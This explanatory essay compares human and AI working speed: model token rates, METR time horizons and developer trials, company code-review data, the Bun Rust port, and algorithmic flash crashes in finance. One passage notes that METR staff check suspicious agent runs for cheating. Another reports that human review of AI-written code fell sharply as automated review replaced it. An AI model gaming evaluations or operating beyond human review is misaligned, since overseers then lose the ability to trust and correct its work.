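Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who commented on the work for The New York Times, objected that it ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He expected the rate to be vastly higher if those signals were included, but called the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. The estimate uses 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. It treats every combination of positions as equally likely and each sample as independent of the last, but someone who is standing now will almost certainly still be standing a tenth of a second later. The true rate must therefore be lower,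 though it could be much lower and still exceed 10 bits a second.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the estimate as a measure of the choices a person makes, not of all brain activity. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a new turn only a few times a second. Each turn also involves grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch, but the estimate excludes these because they only carry out a choice the person has already made.

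Neuroscientists also disagree about whether thought could be faster than the behaviour that expresses it. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador says that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought, and that neural engineering may never get around it. Jiang considers this an open question, because all the measurements come from people performing set tasks with their ordinary bodies. The Rubik's cube and card tests make it less likely that thought is much faster than movement can show, but they test only one kind of thinking, memorisation.

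A low rate of choices can also involve a great deal of computation. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, nearly all of which the brain discards, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about as many bits per second as a whole person's behaviour. A mathematician who works all morning to find out whether a conjecture is true produces one bit, if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Bits per second are therefore a poor measure of thinking time, in a person or in a machine.

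### How fast the best models write

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) introduced a faster tier for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company then called its most intelligent model. OpenAI says the tier produces up to 750 tokens a second, or one every 1.3 milliseconds. That is up to 14 times the speed of its Standard tier, which implies about 54 tokens a second for Standard. Only selected customers have access to the preview, and OpenAI did not announce a price or a time to the first token.

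The chip maker Cerebras supplies the hardware. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on the company's website, that each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and holds 44 gigabytes of fast memory. The model's parameters stay on the chips, so they don't have to be fetched repeatedly from separate memory. Each token moves from one wafer to the next as it passes through the model's layers. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 23 chips.

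Er compares Ultrafast with the speeds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported for two Anthropic models. By this comparison, Ultrafast is 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5 and five times faster than Claude Opus 4.8 in Fast mode, which implies that the two models produce about 68 and 150 tokens a second. Ultrafast's 750 tokens a second is the maximum stated by the companies that sell the service, so the difference in everyday use may be smaller.

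Speeds have risen since 2022, but much more on special hardware than on ordinary tiers. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope et al., 2022) reports a best time of 29 milliseconds per token, or about 34 tokens a second, for the largest version of Google's PaLM, a leading model at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol on Standard, at an implied 54 tokens a second, is about 1.6 times as fast, and Fable 5, at an implied 68, is about twice as fast. The improvement in hardware and software is probably larger than these ratios, because the PaLM figure was the best Google measured and the newer ones describe ordinary commercial service. Ultrafast is about 22 times as fast as PaLM. Small models can be even faster. According to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, OpenAI released a small programming model in February 2026 that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second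 on Cerebras chips.

Newer models do not necessarily answer faster, because they may write out long reasoning first. On the *GDPval* tasks, GPT-5 took more than three times as long as the older GPT-4o.

### From tokens to a speed ratio

At three quarters of a word per token, 750 tokens a second is about 34,000 words a minute. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need 140 seconds to read what the model writes in one. The ratio is higher for slower human activities:

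| Human activity | Words per minute | Ratio for Standard | Ratio for Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 67 | 940 |
| Typing on a keyboard, average | 51 | 47 | 660 |
| Typing on a keyboard, expert | 120 | 20 | 280 |
| Conversation | 160 | 15 | 210 |
| Silent reading of non-fiction | 238 | 10 | 140 |

A person's reading speed gives the most cautious comparison with a model's writing speed, because reading is the fastest of these human activities. But reading and writing are different tasks, and a model can read many tokens in parallel. Typing is more similar to a model's writing, although an expert copying a manuscript doesn't have to decide what to write.

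Even the Standard tier writes ten times faster than most people read, so once the text has started to appear, Ultrafast saves little time for someone who reads every word of a long answer. Ultrafast matters more when the model writes a lot that nobody reads, such as hidden reasoning or instructions to other programs.

The ratios in the table assume that the model needs as many tokens as the person would. If it needs *k* times as many, the speed ratio against a person who handles *h* words a minute is

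45*r* / (*hk*)

where *r* is the number of tokens a second and 45 converts tokens a second into words a minute. With *r* = 750, *h* = 240 and *k* = 20, the ratio falls from 140 to 7. On the Standard tier it would be 0.5, so the person would finish in half the time.

Hidden reasoning can raise *k* well above 20 if one counts only the words in the final answer. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast through Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and Er reports that the run took 11 hours and 11 minutes. If the model worked on one question at a time, it had about 16 seconds for each, enough to write up to 12,000 tokens. The final answers are usually short, so most of that text would be reasoning. But a person would also think before answering, and nobody knows how many words of silent thought to count for the person.

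Delays unrelated to writing speed lower the ratio further. Suppose a reply has 400 tokens and the first one takes a second to arrive on either tier. Ultrafast then needs about 1.5 seconds and Standard about 8.5, so a fourteenfold gain in writing speed makes the reply less than six times faster. Agents, which are models that act through other software, wait longer. An agent might search a database, run a program or open a web page, and it usually can't continue until the result arrives.

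Cerebras found a similar gap between writing speed and task speed on *GDPval*. It reports that Ultrafast completed the tasks 5.6 times faster than the same model on the Standard tier, with no loss of quality. If writing was 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing took 88% of the time on Standard and everything else took 12%. On Ultrafast, everything else would take about 65% of the shorter total. Even instant writing would then make the tasks only 8.7 times faster than on Standard. Cerebras ran this test on its own product, and these percentages would change if the average writing speed was below the maximum.

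Fable 5 writes 11 times more slowly than GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast, but in the company's comparison it took only seven times as long on Humanity's Last Exam, at 78 hours and 27 minutes. The two models ran in different software and may have written different amounts of reasoning, so the sevenfold difference doesn't measure the effect of the hardware.

### Why tokens are a poor unit of thought

Developers split text into tokens differently, so two models can use different numbers of tokens for the same sentence. A token count also gives equal weight to a predictable comma and the number that solves a problem, and a typical model does about the same amount of calculation for each.

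Measuring thinking speed in tokens per second can make a less efficient model look faster. If one model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens and another needs 20,000 but writes tokens five times as fast, the second takes twice as long.

Words are no better as a measure of human thought. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's knowledge and situation. When one accountant tells another to check the lease, the first may have spent an hour on the accounts or glanced at one line. To measure how much faster a model does that job, someone has to give an accountant and the model the same accounts, judge what each finds and time the whole job.

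## Time taken on whole tasks in trials and workplaces

Some well-known figures for AI progress come in hours or multiples but don't measure how fast a model works. One is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model try the same tasks several times and records only how often it succeeds. Finally, METR fits a curve to the success rates, of the form

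1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the formula gives 50%, so *H* is the time horizon. The formula does not include the model's running time, so a model that finishes a two-hour task in five minutes gets the same result as one that needs five hours, if they succeed equally often.

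A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and is easy to mistake for the time an AI system spends running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report, describes METR as finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but METR had estimated that the model would succeed at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. If the model worked four times as fast as a person, it would finish such a task in four hours. METR warns against this misreading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

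Anthropic's report also contains a speed figure, but it measures how fast programs run after Claude has rewritten them. According to a summary on the Gaugr blog, Claude's result on a test of code optimisation rose from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup in less than a year. A 52-fold speedup means that a program that used to take 52 minutes now takes one, however long Claude spent rewriting it.

### How long agents take

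METR roughly estimates that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it. The agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions. They look up less, and they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. Many also write code faster than a person can.

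The people in METR's comparison were new to the projects, as a new employee or freelancer would be. METR thinks professionals who know the work would probably take less time, so the agents' lead over them would be smaller.

The comparison also leaves out the tasks that agents fail. If a person has to redo them, as with the rejected drafts in *GDPval*, the speed ratio falls. For an agent that works five times as fast as a person but fails half the time, as it does at its 50% time horizon, the ratio falls from 5 to 1.4, and it would be only 2 even if the agent worked instantly.

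Running the agent again often doesn't help, because many failures happen on tasks it fails every time. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third.

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared people and agents under the same time limits on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, but extra time helped them less. Although the models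 are long out of date, the results show that a speed ratio can depend on how good the work has to be, since these agents reached a modest score sooner than the experts but fell behind at higher scores.

METR needs about 1,000 runs to estimate a model's time horizon. In theory these would take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks down, some tasks need repair and several people check suspicious runs for cheating.

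### Trials that assigned AI at random

At work, people often share a task with an AI system instead of handing it over completely, so the relevant measure is how long the two take together. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed 16 software developers on 246 tasks. The developers chose the tasks from their own to-do lists, in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. AI use was randomly allowed or prohibited for each task. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

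The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, a speed ratio of 0.84. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, which would be a speed ratio of 1.25.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that developers used AI on their hardest tasks. But the trial was small, and the confidence interval for the increase in completion time runs from 2% to 39%. It also covered only developers who knew their projects very well, using tools that are now old. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites several other controlled experiments in which developers completed isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI.

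METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence of a speedup.

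METR believes the true effect was larger, because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

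Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI reduces to two hours each. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a speed ratio of 3. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the measured ratio is 1.1. The real distortion was probably smaller, since METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis of the data, found a speedup of about 6% overall and 5% to 25% in different contexts. An adjustment for selection that deliberately favoured high values gave 20%.

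Some developers in the second trial also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had started an agent on it and done unrelated work until it finished. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, or one hour with an agent, of which the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result. The speed ratio is 3 in clock time but 18 in the developer's own working time. A developer with several agents could therefore finish many more tasks a week even if each one took as long as before.

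Surveys avoid the need to recruit people to work without AI, but they depend on people's own estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. The value of work is not the same as its speed, but the first trial is still a reason to treat these estimates cautiously, because its developers also believed that the tools of early 2025 were helping them. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

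### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records can follow hundreds of people for years, but those people aren't randomly assigned to use AI. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review before adding them to the product. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

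The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

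The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods compared new users only with developers who had not yet started. They put average output after adopting AI at 1.14 and 1.18 times its earlier level, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and reached twice its earlier level after about nine months. A short trial could miss much of this gain. But productive developers also use AI more, so high output may partly cause heavy use.

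The gain also depended on the age of the software. AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, which used mature projects, although the newer projects at this company also used more modern technology.

The company did not increase its capacity for human review as fast as its output of code. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mainly with automated reviewers:

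| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human review sped up only a little, judging by these shares multiplied by the growth in volume. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

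Among pull requests that people reviewed, those the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks can miss defects that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain, so the full effect of less human review on quality remains unknown.

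Other organisations show a similar but less uniform decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use than for others. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very active people produced it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

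### From lines of code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to find out how much of the extra code written with AI tools led to new releases. It compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

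They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of related changes, by about 40%. Adding the agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding the autonomous ones brought it to 180%. The combined effect of all three was much larger at the start of the process than at the end:

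| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because an AI model may write ten lines where a person would write three. But the increase is also smaller for releases than for pull requests. MIT Sloan's article on the study attributes this to the human-led tasks later in the process, such as reviewing code and preparing a release.

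Demirer and colleagues express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At zero, it can't do so at all. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage needs. If the two inputs have equal weight, human effort stays the same and the earlier output grows by a factor of *x*, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

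((*x*^−3 + 1) / 2)^(−1/3)

With 2.5 times the input, output rises to 1.23 times its former level, and even unlimited input would raise it to only 1.26 times. The equal weights are just an example, but any elasticity below 1 limits output in this way. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, which with equal weights would let output at most double.

Developers may adopt a new tool when they start a large project, so the tool may not cause all the extra activity. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to coding tools without AI. They also tested whether activity was already rising faster among future users, and found that it was not. Their results are still less certain than those of a randomised trial would be, and they rely mainly on public projects, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

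They also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of the apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

AI can also write a large share of code while total output rises only slightly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, which are short self-contained pieces of code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to GitHub, but increased quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

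### Where the saved time goes

If AI saves an hour on a task, the worker can finish earlier, improve the result or start something else. According to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026), researchers followed a US technology company with about 200 workers for eight months and found that AI increased employees' output but did not reduce their workload.

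The developers in the study by He and colleagues didn't work less either. Their average number of active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Extra days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain in output, so most of it came from doing more per day. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code, but the records can't show whether they did. Managers' pull requests rose by 86%, the largest relative increase, probably because AI allowed people who had written little code to contribute more.

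The time savings also came with higher spending on computing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer who submitted code, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Many of METR's alternatives to its second trial would measure more directly what people do with the time they save. They include studies of how people spend their hours and trials that assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. Such trials would count the extra work developers take on, but developers who depend on AI would be even less willing to join them.

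### The Bun port

AI agents can sometimes do projects that would take people too long to attempt. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and memory-handling errors kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many such errors. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and supervised the port, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

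Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, gives approximate times for most of the stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation, and then tested the method on three of the 1,448 files.
2. In the first full run, agents disrupted each other's unfinished work within two minutes. Sorting out such problems took about a day. Sumner had Claude change the agents' instructions and divided 64 agents among four separate copies of the project.
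3. The agents translated all the files in about two days. For each piece of work, two other agents looked for faults and another made corrections.
4. The new program did not compile at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors in roughly 12 hours, mostly while Sumner's team slept.
5. Getting Bun's existing tests to run and pass took about five more days.

A year divided by 11 days gives a speed ratio of 33, but that ratio doesn't measure the speed of a single agent. At its peak, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 for each of its 64 agents. The agents could also work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a forty-hour working week. The year is Sumner's estimate, since nobody did the port by hand.

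Writing the code took up only part of the 11 days. According to Sumner's log, the agents added about 796,000 lines on the first day and about 5,000 on the seventh, when they were mostly fixing faults. Review did not delay the port as it did at the company with the pull requests, because nobody tried to read all of the new code, which ran to more than a million lines. Sumner relied on agents that reviewed other agents' work and on a set of tests that worked for both the old version and the new one and made about a million checks. He read the agents' output for problems, and when he found one, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

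The port is therefore weak evidence about projects without such tests. Gergely adds that it needed a motivated engineer with deep knowledge of the code and a willingness to spend a lot, since the computing would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The case was also unusually favourable because Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to the model Claude Fable 5.

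The public had to wait much longer than 11 days. Anthropic began using the Rust version inside Claude Code on 17 June, about a month after the port. On 19 July, 66 days after the port ended, Willison (2026) found that the latest numbered release of Bun still dated from 12 May and that the public could get the Rust version only as a preview. If a port by hand had also needed 66 days before release, counting that wait for both ports would reduce the speed ratio from 33 to less than 6.

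### Anthropic's own research

Anthropic has more access to its own models than any customer, so it is a good place to look for AI's effects on a whole field of research. According to gentic.news, Anthropic asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. The staff may have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did, and the poll had no comparison group working without AI.

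Even an accurate fourfold increase would not mean that research advanced four times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law.

The company's formal assessments are more cautious than its staff's estimates. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its own model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, and that the model did not meet the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI. It did rate the model's AI research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. In the poll, staff estimated how much more they each produced, while the threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, so both results could be correct.

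## Market and security events that outran human response

Computers choose, send and match most orders in financial markets, so trading mostly doesn't have to wait for people the way a software company with mandatory human review does. Finance has the longest record of what happens when machines act faster than the people responsible for them, because trading firms were competing on speed long before language models could write programs.

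### The crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices had been falling for much of the day. The main indices were down by more than 4% when they dropped a further 5–6% within minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the country's two market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The Dow Jones index lost 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of them in the next fifteen.

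The fall was steepest in the E-Mini, a contract that lets traders bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives many of the clock times:

- **2:32 p.m.** A computer program begins selling E-Mini contracts for a large mutual fund, which wants to sell $4.1 billion worth.
- **2:41.** The price starts to fall sharply. Over the next four and a half minutes the E-Mini loses 5%, and a large fund that tracks the same index loses 6%.
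- **2:45:28.** CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, automatically stops trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. In testimony for CME, Duffy (2010) put the reopening price at 1056.75 and the price three minutes later at 1097, a rise of almost 4%.

The regulators' explanation involves a feedback loop between two kinds of program. The fund's program set its selling pace by the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time" (report quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term sellers as a group had sold about 80,000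 more than they bought, while long-term buyers had taken only about 50,000.

Nanex, a firm that sells market data, disputed this account. It found that the fund's program sold only to traders who came forward to buy, and made most of its sales after the price had reached its lowest point. Nanex blamed delays in price data and floods of orders that traders cancelled immediately. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. But their usual behaviour made prices swing more widely when the selling was so heavy.

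Regulators took far longer to explain the crash than CME's system took to interrupt it. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, preliminary findings came 12 days after the crash, the full report after 147 days and recommendations after 288. But two weeks after the crash, while staff were still investigating the cause, the chairman of the SEC said the agency was already working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks.

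### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the system that sent its orders to exchanges. Knight had installed new code in the system incorrectly, and the code triggered an old, defective function that Knight had never removed. The system no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

The SEC (2013) found that in the first 45 minutes after the market opened, Knight's system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second. Knight traded 397 million shares, was left with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions, and eventually lost more than $460 million. According to Finextra, prices moved erratically in more than 140 stocks, and a group of investors had to rescue the firm from bankruptcy.

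Knight's staff noticed the problem during the 45 minutes it lasted, but as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes, the system kept sending orders while they looked for the fault. Before the market opened, another Knight system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the order system and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

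A simple automatic check might have stopped the orders when the staff failed to. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. At the average rate, the outgoing orders would have exceeded the 212 that entered in about a seventh of a second. A practical limit would have to be higher, because a working system splits large customer orders into many small ones, but even a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped the system within 15 seconds. Knight's tool for monitoring financial risk couldn't stop orders.

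### Crashes that last less than a second

The crash of 2010 and Knight's losses took minutes, but many price movements are over before a person could notice them. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that markets behave differently at such speeds. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), describes a search of share prices from 2006 to 2011. An event counted as extreme if a price moved at least ten times in the same direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. The search found 18,520 such crashes and upward spikes, roughly a dozen per trading day. The two illustrated in the paper each took 25 milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

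A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people take about a second to notice something and respond. Johnson and colleagues tested whether the sizes of price crashes and spikes followed a power law, a statistical pattern common in prices over longer periods. Events longer than a second fitted it well, but the fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They took this as evidence that machines alone set prices during these shorter events, while people still influence the longer ones.

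They explain the difference by crowding. In their model, *N* traders watch the last *m* price movements, and each uses whichever of its strategies has worked best so far. The number of different strategies is

2^(*m* + 1)

A program that must react within milliseconds has to be simple, so it can use only a few past price movements. If it uses three (*m* = 3), there are 16 possible strategies. With 160 traders, about ten share each strategy, and those ten buy or sell together without intending to. In such a crowded market, the typical size of a price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders, *N*. When there are more strategies than traders, swings grow only with √*N*. A hundred times as many traders would make swings 100 times larger in the crowded market but only ten times larger in the uncrowded one.

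The model can produce sudden crashes and rebounds without outside news, which shows that crowding could cause such events. Johnson and colleagues couldn't show that it did, because the price data don't include who made each trade.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) later gave a simpler explanation, tracing 68% of 5,140 events to one type of order, the intermarket sweep order. This order lets a trader buy or sell on one exchange at worse prices than those available elsewhere, provided the trader also sends orders to every exchange showing a better price. Those orders need to cover only the shares on offer at each exchange's best price, so the rest of a large order can trade at progressively worse prices on a single exchange. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds through 58 trades, 57 of which were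 marked as intermarket sweep orders.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, looked for signs of the rapid exchanges between machines that Johnson and colleagues had proposed. If many small orders drive a crash, the price should move in small steps. But in about 60% of 5,529 events, a single large order, which a person could have placed, moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. This evidence is limited because the data recorded time only to the nearest second, and an event could contain many trades within one second.

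In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used data with much finer timing and found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had usually begun to widen before an event started. Most events happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when few traders are offering to buy or sell. They conclude that thin trading is the main cause, because a modest order can then move the price a long way.

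| Study | Prices examined | Events | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Many stocks, 2006–2011 | 18,520 | Programs crowding into the same strategies |
| Golub and colleagues | US stocks, four months in 2008 and 2010 | 5,140 | Market rules and sweep orders |
| Braun and colleagues | S&P 500 stocks, 2007–2008 | 5,529 | Single large orders |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 stocks, 2014 | 526 | Thin trading |
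| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 stocks, 2021 | 1,461 | Thin trading |

The three later explanations are compatible, because a large sweep order moves the price most when few other orders are waiting. None of them requires machines to react to one another. But even if a person starts the event, nobody can intervene before it ends, as the events Golub and colleagues examined lasted 413 milliseconds on average.

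These events also do less harm than you might expect from their number. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost completely reversed after a single trade, although about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the price change even many trades later. The worst can still be expensive. When BATS, then the third-largest electronic stock exchange in the US, began selling its own shares to the public in March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds. BATS withdrew the shares the same day.

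### Why traders pay for milliseconds

Firms spend large sums to save fractions of a second. Golub and colleagues mention a $300 million transatlantic cable meant to save five milliseconds, and a $250 million Singapore Exchange project with a claimed average response time of less than 90 microseconds per order. At that speed, the exchange could answer more than 7,000 orders one after another in the time a chess grandmaster takes to recognise checkmate.

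*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes this spending to the fact that exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trader is offering 10,000 shares of an index fund at $100.00 when the E-Mini rises, so that each share is now worth $100.05. The first firm to reach the offer makes $500, and a firm that arrives a millisecond later makes nothing. The trader who made the offer is also racing to cancel it before anyone accepts, to avoid the loss.

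Speed is therefore valuable only if it exceeds that of other traders. If every firm becomes ten times faster, the same $500 goes to whichever is slightly ahead, and all of them have paid for new equipment. Investors who take no part in the race also pay, because traders who sometimes lose money on outdated offers protect themselves by asking slightly more when they sell and paying slightly less when they buy.

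### Slowing or stopping the market

The oldest remedy is a circuit breaker, which stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. During CME's five-second pause in 2010, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange didn't carry any of them out (IFM, 2011). This gave new buyers time to place orders before the next sale. The pause also kept the falling price from setting off stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a certain level and so push it down further.

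The timing suggests that the pause helped. It came exactly when the E-Mini reached its lowest price of the day, and in their slides, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff date the start of the rebound to the pause. But a pause that triggers at an extreme price will often come near a turning point anyway, and one case can't show how much further the price would have fallen without it.

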